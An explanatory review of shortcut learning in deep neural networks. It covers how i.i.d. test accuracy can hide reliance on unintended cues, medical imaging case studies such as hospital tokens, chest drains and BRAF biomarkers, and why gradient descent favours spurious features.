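# Unintended cues in deep neural networks and the case for post-hoc explanation

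## What does a high test accuracy show, and what does it leave open?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into species, chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, or online comments into abusive and harmless. Many of today's classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nobody writes the rule that such a network uses to tell a cow from a camel. The network learns it from examples, so the rule may rely on something the designers didn't intend, such as the pasture behind the cow. The pasture is then an *unintended cue*, a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with what the designers want the classifier to recognise. The shape of the animal, which they do want it to use, is the *intended feature*. A network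 that relies on an unintended cue can score very high on its test and still fail when the cue is missing or misleading.

### What a random split guarantees

Training starts from examples that people have labelled. For each one, the training procedure computes the network's answer and a penalty, the loss, which grows as the answer gets further from the label. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The goal is to find the network f that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the xᵢ are the n inputs, the yᵢ their labels and ℓ the loss. Because the loss depends only on the answers and the labels, a network trained to recognise cows can use any feature that lowers the average, even one that isn't part of the cow.

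A low training loss proves little, because a large network can memorise its examples. Engineers therefore set part of the data aside and measure accuracy on it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The engineers pick the held-out part at random, so apart from chance differences it resembles the rest in every respect, including the cameras, the breeds and the share of cows on grass. Such test examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is a separate draw from the distribution that supplied the training examples. According to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, practitioners often forgo theoretical guarantees in advance and certify a network afterwards by testing it.

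*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes the error rate on the test set from the expected error, which is the rate over an endless supply of new examples from the same source. The test set gives a sound estimate of the expected error if nobody has used the test data to build the model, the data are i.i.d., and there are enough examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that accuracy measured on m test examples differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). This bound is about 1.3% for 1,000 images and a margin of five percentage points, and below 0.1% for 10,000 images and a margin of two points. Estimating the expected error this way requires no knowledge of how the network reaches its answers, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

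Researchers reuse one public test set for years and keep whatever scores best on it, so their models are not fully independent of the test set. In theory, this weakens the guarantee, but it seems to have done less harm than one might fear. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models with better scores on an old test set also did better on a new one, and that a fresh test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed no overfitting.

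A test score is usually a reliable estimate, but it is harder to establish what it estimates. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST. As Freiesleben and Zezulka argue, this supports claims about images from the same source, but wider claims need further premises. To conclude that a network can read handwriting, we would also have to assume that the dataset represents that task and that the score would be about as high on other reasonable versions of the dataset. The test provides no evidence for either assumption.

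Psychologists ran into this problem in the early 1900s with Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered sums by tapping his hoof. In September 1904 a commission of 13 people looked for trickery and correctly concluded that there was none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps approached the correct number. Public exhibitions were in effect i.i.d. tests, because the questioner stood in view and knew the answer each time. More exhibitions of the same kind would only have strengthened the belief that Hans could do arithmetic.

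### Four nested sets of decision rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of the Clever Hans effect. The researchers trained a network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, or the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers controlled for location, because it had learned where the objects were and not what they looked like.

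Their taxonomy places this result among all the rules that the network could have acquired:

- **All decision rules.** Most are useless. "Answer *star* if there is a white pixel" belongs here, since stars and moons both contain white pixels.
- **Rules that fit the training data.** This smaller set still includes rules that amount to memorising the training pictures and break down on new ones.
- **Rules that also pass the i.i.d. test.** The toy problem has at least three: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars).
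- **The intended rule.** Going by shape keeps working when the objects move or change size.

A *shortcut* is a rule that relies on an unintended cue. It passes the i.i.d. test, where the test data are like the training data, but fails on other data. The i.i.d. test detects memorisation, as it was designed to, but it cannot separate shape from location because the two rules give the same answer on every picture in the test. Pictures with random sizes would expose pixel counting, and pictures with random positions would expose the location rule, but each test detects only reliance on the cue it varies.

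Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on who is judging, and that for complex problems people mostly cannot write it down, which is why they need machine learning. They also note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used the shortcut of classifying by location, so whether a network takes a shortcut depends on the network as well as the data.

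Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes, and the choice affects which cases count. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it no longer does once the model is in use. Read strictly, this definition excludes the stars and moons, where the network used location even though shape fully determined the label and location added no information in training. A definition based on which tests a rule passes and fails includes this case. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, distinguishes the cues that correlate with a label in a dataset from the cues, possibly far fewer, that a particular model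 relies on. Finding grass behind most of the cows shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model uses it.

### A worked example with 1,000 images

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 500 show cows and 500 show camels. Of the cows, 490 stand on grass and 10 on sand, while 490 of the camels stand on sand and 10 on grass. A classifier that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is therefore right on 980 photographs, or 98%. A second classifier ignores the ground and is right 95% of the time, wherever the animal stands.

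| | Images | Ground rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Cows on sand | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Camels on sand | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Camels on grass | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| **I.i.d. test accuracy** | 1,000 | 98% | 95% |
| **Average group accuracy** | | 50% | 95% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 95% |

An i.i.d. test keeps the original proportions, so the ground rule scores three points higher. Collecting more test images of the same kind would not help, because by Hoeffding's inequality the two scores would concentrate more tightly around 98% and 95%. The engineers would then pick the shortcut with more confidence.

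The lower rows come from dividing the test data into one group for each combination of label and cue, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The cows on sand and the camels on grass are the *minority groups*, the examples for which the cue is absent or points to the wrong class. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define the two summary measures in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Average group accuracy* is the mean of the group accuracies, which equals the accuracy the model would have on a test set with four equally large groups. Sagawa and colleagues use "average accuracy" to mean ordinary i.i.d. accuracy, in which the large groups dominate. For the ground rule, that accuracy is 98%, while the average group accuracy is 50%.

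Whether the ground rule is the worse classifier depends on where it is used. Its accuracy equals the share of pictures in which the ground agrees with the animal, so it beats the animal rule only when that share is above 95%. At 98%, it makes 20 mistakes per thousand pictures, while the animal rule makes 50. If the pattern reverses, the ground rule does worse than a coin toss. Ye and colleagues note that a grass field is useful context for recognising a cow, that methods that raise worst-group accuracy often lower average accuracy, and that removing such correlations may not always be wise. But the ground rule misclassifies every animal on the wrong ground. If the pictures showed patients instead of cows, a rule that was wrong about every member of a small group would be hard to defend, however high its average accuracy.

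If only the proportions of the groups change, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, because it is a weighted average of the group accuracies. This is why Sagawa and colleagues train models to perform well on the worst group.

Real networks tend to learn something between the two rules. For their Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, usually the matching one. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A ResNet50, a standard image network, reached 97.3% accuracy on the i.i.d. test but 60.0% on the worst group. It was 100% accurate on every group of training images, so the training results did not reveal this weakness. The network had not ignored the birds altogether, since a rule based only on the background would have scored zero on the worst group.

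*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong indicator that a model relies on a spurious correlation. The drop does not seem to be proof. A network may also do badly on a group because it has seen few examples of it, or because the group's images are harder for some unrelated reason.

### Two ways for the data to change

Worst-group accuracy sets a minimum for a model's accuracy only while the images within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds. The performance of one competing training method dropped by about 34.7%, although it had scored slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data.

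*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it covers two situations. In the first, the inputs become unfamiliar or harder to recognize, for example because of fog or a different camera, but the cows are still on grass. ImageNet-C, one of the benchmarks that Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues list in the journal version of their article, tests for this by applying 15 kinds of image corruption to standard test pictures. In the second, the link between cue and label breaks, as in the test data described in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), where the correlation is weaker than in training or inverted. The pictures may then be sharp and a cow on a beach easy to see, but it contradicts the rule that cows appear on grass.

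Robustness to one kind of change, such as blur, is little evidence of robustness to another, such as the loss of a shortcut. In light fog, the colour of the ground may still be visible when the animal's outline is not, so a network that relies on the ground could well do better than one that relies on the animal. An engineer who tested only for blur and noise would mistake this for a strength. A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous. A new hospital may have both a different X-ray machine and a different share of sick patients, and the drop alone does not show whether the images became harder to classify or a shortcut stopped working.

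Group accuracies can distinguish between the explanations only if someone has already thought of the cue and labelled the test images for it. Ye and colleagues call knowledge of the groups a strong assumption that often requires experts, and point out that some cues may be low-level patterns that people cannot perceive. A deep network is also a *black box*, because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot read the reasons for a decision from its parameters. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards.

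Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, use post-hoc explanations to look for unintended cues without listing candidates beforehand. Their method finds the parts of a recording that account for a classifier's decisions, has audio-language models caption them, and has a language model extract the concepts that recur. A person can then check those concepts for anything suspicious. The researchers tested the method on datasets in which they controlled whether a spurious correlation was present, so they already knew whether there was one to find.

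## Which unintended cues have been found in accurate classifiers?

Researchers don't know which unintended cue to look for in a classifier unless they built the spurious correlation into the data themselves. The cues described here were found in several ways. Most of the well-documented cases come from medicine, probably because hospitals record which scanner took an image, which ward ordered it and how the staff had treated the patient. Researchers can use those records to check whether a good score depends on something other than the disease.

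Most of these studies report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with a tie counting as half. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's disease rate

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia was labelled on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of this gap was real, because most Mount Sinai images showed inpatients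 too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling also contributed, because Mount Sinai images were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

With rates this far apart, a rule can ignore the lungs, rank every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and still do well. The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the rates above, Mount Sinai supplied about 2,870 positive and 5,520 negative images, and the NIH about 265 positive and 21,800 negative ones. So 91.5% of the positives came from Mount Sinai and 79.8% of the negatives from the NIH. For a random pair of one positive and one negative image, there are three possibilities:

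- The positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH (0.915 × 0.798, or 73% of pairs). The rule ranks them correctly.
- The positive image is from the NIH and the negative one from Mount Sinai (1.7%). The rule ranks them the wrong way round.
- Both images are from the same hospital (about 25%). The rule gives a tie, which counts as half.

The AUC is 0.73 + 0.126, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran such a rule on the test images and got 0.861. In general, the AUC of a rule like this is (a + b)/2, where a is the share of positives from the high-rate hospital and b is the share of negatives from the low-rate one.

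A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set. It scored lower on each hospital's images alone (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH), because identifying the hospital doesn't help rank patients who all attend the same one. On the Indiana images, which were not used in training, it scored 0.815. It therefore ranked Indiana patients about as well as it ranked patients within either training hospital. The drop from 0.931 mostly shows that the pooled score was inflated, although it is usually described as a model failing at a new hospital. The Indiana figure is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885), because only 39 of those images were positive.

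A further experiment gives better evidence that the cue harmed performance. Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network scored 0.739 on internal test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The confidence intervals of the two Indiana scores overlap, but all four samples with unequal rates gave a higher internal score and a lower Indiana score than the balanced sample. The network therefore probably learned less about lungs when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia.

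To test whether an X-ray reveals its hospital, the researchers trained a separate network to identify the source. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A heat map showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

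The risk remains even when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from the wards and those from the emergency department, without one mistake in 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours.

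### Hip fractures, scanners and patients

In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to detect fractures on 17,587 hip X-rays. On 5,970 other X-rays, of which 207 showed a fracture, it had an AUC of 0.78. The same kind of image features also predicted the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79). Variables from the hospital's records predicted fractures better than the images did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the images brought no improvement.

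To test whether the fracture classifier used those variables, the researchers compared the 207 fracture images with several sets of images without fractures. They chose the first set at random. For the others, they matched each fracture patient with someone who had no fracture but was similar in age and sex, then in all recorded patient traits (including body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and finally also in the scanner and other hospital variables. If a variable is the same in both groups, the classifier can't use it to tell them apart.

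| Images without fractures | AUC | Fractures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

With full matching, the classifier did no better than chance. The number of detected fractures barely changed, as expected, since the fracture images stayed the same, but false alarms rose from 23% to 63%. The classifier had been flagging people who resembled fracture patients and whom the hospital had handled like fracture patients.

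Badgeley and colleagues then repeated the test on another group's hip fracture model, and its AUC was 0.99 with and without matching. They had fewer variables to match on, so they could have missed a cue, but a score that high under matching is hard to explain unless the model detects fractures. The design of the first classifier may explain some of the difference. It took its features from a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, and averaged every feature over the whole image. A thin fracture line could easily disappear, while the overall look a scanner gives its images would remain. Zech and colleagues similarly suspected that shrinking X-rays removes medical detail and makes networks depend more on confounding factors.

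### Traces of a doctor's decision

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. In 2017, Luke Oakden-Rayner of the University of Adelaide pointed out that drains were common in the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax. A network could therefore learn to detect the tube, which is easy to see, instead of the air, which may be subtle.

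Two years later he and his colleagues tested this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They divided the pneumothorax cases into those with a drain, which were the majority, and those without. Performance on the cases without a drain was far worse than the overall result suggested. A detector would matter most for those patients, since a drain means someone has already found and treated the problem.

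*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also identified drains as a cue, using slice discovery, a method that searches the test data for groups of images on which a model does unusually well or badly. The share of images with drains differed between these groups, so the researchers checked the model's confidence directly. In two datasets, the model was more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present. This was true for both men and women, and for patients with and without a pneumothorax. The higher confidence in patients without a pneumothorax rules out the simpler explanation that drains merely go with larger and more obvious pneumothoraces.

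Testing at another hospital might not have exposed the classifier's reliance on chest drains, because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with them. The correlation between drains and pneumothorax would hold in the new data, and the score would stay high.

Surgical ink on the skin is also a trace of a doctor's judgement. Dermatologists mark a spot when they find it suspicious or plan to remove it, so ink may be more common next to melanomas than next to harmless moles. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma network on spots with and without such markings. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that the network rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there were markings beside them. This significantly reduced its specificity, the share of harmless moles that it correctly clears. This kind of error leads to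 unnecessary worry and surgery, while the error with the drains leaves a collapsed lung undetected.

### COVID-19 detectors in 2020

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined such systems with explanation methods and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The systems also failed on images from new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists left and right markers, annotations, and image borders among the cues.

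DeGrave and colleagues blamed how the teams had gathered their training data, which they called a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, then a and b in the formula from the pneumonia case are both 1, and a rule that identifies only the source has a perfect AUC. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that good results on external data are not enough to show that a model relies on the disease. A cue such as a chest drain can also appear in images from the new hospital.

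### Word overlap in a language test

Text classifiers also rely on unintended cues. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge and the lawyer arrived" implies "The lawyer arrived". In many training examples where the first sentence implies the second, the second reuses words from the first, so a model can do well by answering "implied" whenever the words overlap. That rule fails for "The lawyer was advised by the judge" and "The lawyer advised the judge", because the roles are reversed.

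Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen built a test set of such pairs in 2019. BERT, then a leading language model, was right on about 84% of the examples in the ordinary test, but it got most of the new pairs wrong when the overlap pointed to the wrong answer. The researchers needed no records of where the sentences came from, because they guessed the rule and wrote sentences on which it would fail.

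### Gene mutations and their companions

The medical cases so far date mainly from 2018 to 2020, and most of their cues are obviously irrelevant to the disease once known. Muhammad Dawood and colleagues examined a subtler kind of cue in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, a study published in Nature Biomedical Engineering and announced by the University of Warwick in March 2026.

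A tumour biomarker is a measurable property, such as a gene mutation, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally establish it with a molecular test. Pathologists also routinely stain thin slices of the tumour to examine under a microscope, and a network that could read the biomarker from a scan of a stained slice would give the result faster and more cheaply. *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (The Pathologist, 2026) reports on a study that compared several leading types of model using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Many of the models achieved high overall accuracy.

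The main example is BRAF, a gene mutated in some colorectal cancers. BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of copying errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a model may learn to use this combination of features instead of the signal of the BRAF mutation itself. Kim Branson, a co-author at the drug company GSK, likened this to "predicting rain by looking at umbrellas". The model's predictions are then reliably accurate only when the two occur together.

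Suppose that 150 of 1,000 colorectal tumours have microsatellite instability, and that 60 of these also have a BRAF mutation. Of the other 850 tumours, 40 have the mutation. A model that can recognise the instability but not the mutation gives the 150 unstable tumours a high score and the other 850 a low one.

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated | AUC of the instability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable tumours | 60 | 90 | 0.5 |
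| Stable tumours | 40 | 810 | 0.5 |
| **All tumours** | 100 | 900 | 0.75 |

The rule ranks 60% of the mutated tumours high and 90% of the unmutated ones low, so its overall AUC is 0.75. Within each subgroup it gives every tumour the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. It would miss 40 of the 100 patients with the mutation and wrongly flag 90 patients without it.

Dawood and colleagues used stratification to look for this pattern, measuring accuracy separately in groups of patients who shared another trait, such as high-grade breast cancer or unstable tumours. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* reports that they also used permutation tests. Such tests generally shuffle labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, which is useful when a subgroup is small. Accuracy fell substantially within the subgroups. The Pathologist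 reports similar declines for models that predict microsatellite instability, and for groups defined by tumour grade or total number of mutations. Given the declines in the microsatellite instability models, the confusion seems to run in both directions.

Tumour grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. The researchers used this existing rating as a baseline, testing how well it could predict a biomarker on its own. For certain tasks, grade alone scored around 75% and the models just over 80%, a gain of only about five percentage points. These figures are for biomarkers in general, not BRAF in particular.

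The lower scores within subgroups are harder to interpret than the baseline comparison. If a mutation makes cells look more abnormal, a higher grade is partly an effect of the mutation. Comparing only tumours of the same grade then removes some of the real signal along with the shortcut, so even a model that had learned the right biology would score lower. The baseline comparison avoids this problem because it shows that a doctor who already knows the grade gains little from the model's answer, however the model reaches it.

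Microsatellite instability may not be an unintended cue in the same sense as a metal token, because its connection with BRAF mutations is biological and won't vanish when a hospital buys a new scanner. It could be quite useful to a researcher estimating how common BRAF mutations are in a large group of patients. Treatment, however, depends on the mutation in one particular tumour. According to the study's researchers, quoted in The ASCO Post, the two biomarkers lead to different treatments, so a model that confuses them could steer a patient to the wrong one. A test at a second hospital could easily miss this problem, because the connection is biological and BRAF mutations and instability might occur together there as often as in the training data.

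The researchers still see a use for these models in research, in screening and in deciding which patients to test first, provided that a molecular test confirms the result. According to the University of Warwick, they also call for future models to be tested on subgroups and compared with simple clinical baselines before anyone considers them for routine care.

### Devices of the same model

Photoacoustic imaging is a newer technique in which short laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound. It can show how much oxygen the blood carries, which makes it promising for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network could tell apart individual machines of the same make and model.

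The researchers examined four machines and found that each left its own traces, such as a slightly different laser energy or noise level. One had broken sensors that caused streaks, and in another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The researchers corrected the known faults in images of patients and healthy people from two of the machines. The five correction steps made the images look much more alike, but a network still identified the machine with an AUC of 1.0. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the original area, it reached an AUC of 0.98 with several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one.

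Bender and colleagues then tested whether a disease classifier would use these traces. They trained one version on data in which machine and disease were unrelated, and another on data in which the two were correlated, with a coefficient of magnitude 0.5. (If both machines supply the same number of images and half the people are ill, 75% of the people on one machine have the disease and 25% on the other.) The second version did well on test data with the same correlation or a stronger one, and steadily worse as the correlation weakened and then reversed. The first version did about equally well on all the test sets.

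The version trained on correlated data tended to call people ill if they had been on the first machine and healthy if they had been on the second. The share of healthy people it correctly cleared differed by 50 percentage points between the two machines, compared with 7 points for the version trained on uncorrelated data. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the 50-point gap runs from 19 to 75. The researchers created the correlation by choosing which images to train on, so the experiment shows that a network can and will use such a cue, but not that any diagnostic tool has done so in practice. But a study that scans its patients in one clinic and its healthy volunteers in another would produce the same correlation by accident.

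### How the researchers found the cues

Only one of the eight classifiers, the melanoma network that Winkler and colleagues tested, was a commercial product, on the European market as a medical device. The others were research models that the investigators had trained themselves or taken from published work. These cases are therefore good evidence of what networks tend to learn, but they provide little evidence of how often products in clinical use have the same fault.

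| What mainly exposed the cue | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts about patients, treatment or equipment, used for matching, stratified tests or controlled training samples | Hip fracture, chest drains, BRAF, photoacoustic devices | 4 |
| Test inputs made or altered for the purpose | Surgical ink, word overlap | 2 |
| External validation | Pneumonia | 1 |
| Explanation methods | COVID-19 | 1 |

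Several cases involved more than one method, so the count depends partly on judgement. In the pneumonia study, for instance, a heat map revealed the metal token, but the map was of a network that Zech and colleagues had trained to recognise hospitals because they already suspected that the hospital was a cue. The COVID-19 researchers combined explanations with tests on data from new hospitals. A wider selection of cases would include more cues that explanations exposed, such as the watermark that a classifier used to recognise horses.

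Recorded facts make up a large share of the table partly because researchers were able to test them. Matching and stratified tests, like the group accuracies for cows and camels, cover only the cues that somebody has thought of and recorded.

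## Why does training favour the unintended cue?

A network may recognise a cow by the ground behind it, even though the cow is usually in plain view and a rule based on its shape would do at least as well. The training data often don't determine which rule the network learns, and researchers disagree about what does.

### Many rules fit the data equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on the i.i.d. test. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this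 difference, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 both give early growth of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected under the first pair and about 15% under the second. A fitting procedure may return either pair, depending on its starting values.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the cue carries information that the intended feature lacks. The most accurate model on the i.i.d. test then has to use the cue. They give surgical ink as an example, because the dermatologist who drew the marking may have known something that the photograph doesn't show. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a cue can similarly improve a regression model's performance on data like the training data. In such cases, training has met the objective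 the engineers set. It is harder to explain why a model uses the cue when the intended feature would have been enough.

Models trained in the same way can also fail differently, which structural conflict alone would not explain. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did little to predict how its accuracy on the pixelated photographs would compare with that of the other copies.

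Ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease, which also differed only in their random seed, varied more in performance on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern for skin conditions. Accuracy on one skin type varied more between copies of the classifier than chance would easily explain, though they describe this result as exploratory.

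Pixelation is a loss of image quality, so the ImageNet result doesn't show that any of the copies used a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues came closer to showing this with the language model BERT. They measured how far its judgements about sentences followed the share of women in each profession. The association was strong in some copies and much weaker in others, so the same data and procedure can produce models that rely on a cue to very different degrees.

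### A model with two features

Underspecification explains why a network may learn the wrong rule, but not why it would do so more often than chance. A small example adapted from *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows how training can favour the wrong rule.

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Each input has two numbers, the intended feature x₁ and the cue x₂. The intended feature always equals y, while the cue equals 5y in 95% of cases and −5y in the other 5%. A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and labels the input a cow if the result is positive and a camel if it is negative. It could classify every case correctly using x₁ alone.

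Training starts with both weights at zero and lowers the average logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))). Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. At zero weights, the change in each weight is proportional to the average of y times its feature:

- for the intended feature, the average of y·x₁ is 1;
- for the cue, the average of y·x₂ is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5.

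After one step, the weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to 4.5. For a majority example, y times the classifier's output is proportional to 1 + 4.5 × 5 = 23.5, which is positive, so the classifier is right. For a minority example, it is proportional to 1 − 4.5 × 5 = −21.5, so the classifier is wrong. Its overall accuracy is 95%, although it misclassifies every minority example.

The cue's size matters as well as its reliability. If the cue takes the values ±B and agrees with the label in a fraction p of cases, one training step weights the intended feature and the cue in the ratio 1 to B(2p − 1). The minority examples, where the cue disagrees with the label, are then misclassified when B²(2p − 1) is greater than 1. With B = 1 instead of 5, the same 95% correlation would have caused no errors.

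The first step is not where training ends up, though. When some linear rule gets every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually approaches the *maximum-margin* solution, the rule that keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. To find this solution, take the smallest weights (the lowest w₁² + w₂²) for which y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) is at least 1 on every example. Here there are two conditions:

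- for the majority, w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1;
- for the minority, w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the cue gets no weight. This holds however rare the minority examples are, as long as there is at least one. If there were none, only the first condition would remain, and the solution would be w₁ = 1/26 and w₂ = 5/26, which relies mostly on the cue.

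Training gets to the maximum-margin solution extremely slowly. The figures below are for a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of each step.

| Steps | Ratio of w₁ to w₂ | Minority examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4.5 | All wrong |
| About 240 | 5 to 1 | Changing from wrong to right |
| About 57 million | 50 to 1 | All right |
| Without limit | Cue weight falls to zero relative to w₁ | All right |

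After 57 million steps, the cue still contributes a tenth as much to the output as the intended feature does. Halving that ratio would take more than 100 trillion steps.

### Early steps that training is slow to undo

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect *statistical skew*. While the loss is about the same on every example, the majority dominates the average and pushes up the weight on the cue. Later steps could correct this, but they get smaller as the loss falls. For linear classifiers on data of this kind, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio of the cue's contribution to the intended feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. A stronger correlation makes this ratio larger at any given time.

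To look for the same effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, adding a cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They trained one network on this balanced set and another on a set in which they had duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the contradicting ones by ten to one. Both sets contained the same distinct images, so the second offered no new way of separating the classes. The network trained on the second set still relied more on the cue, both with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

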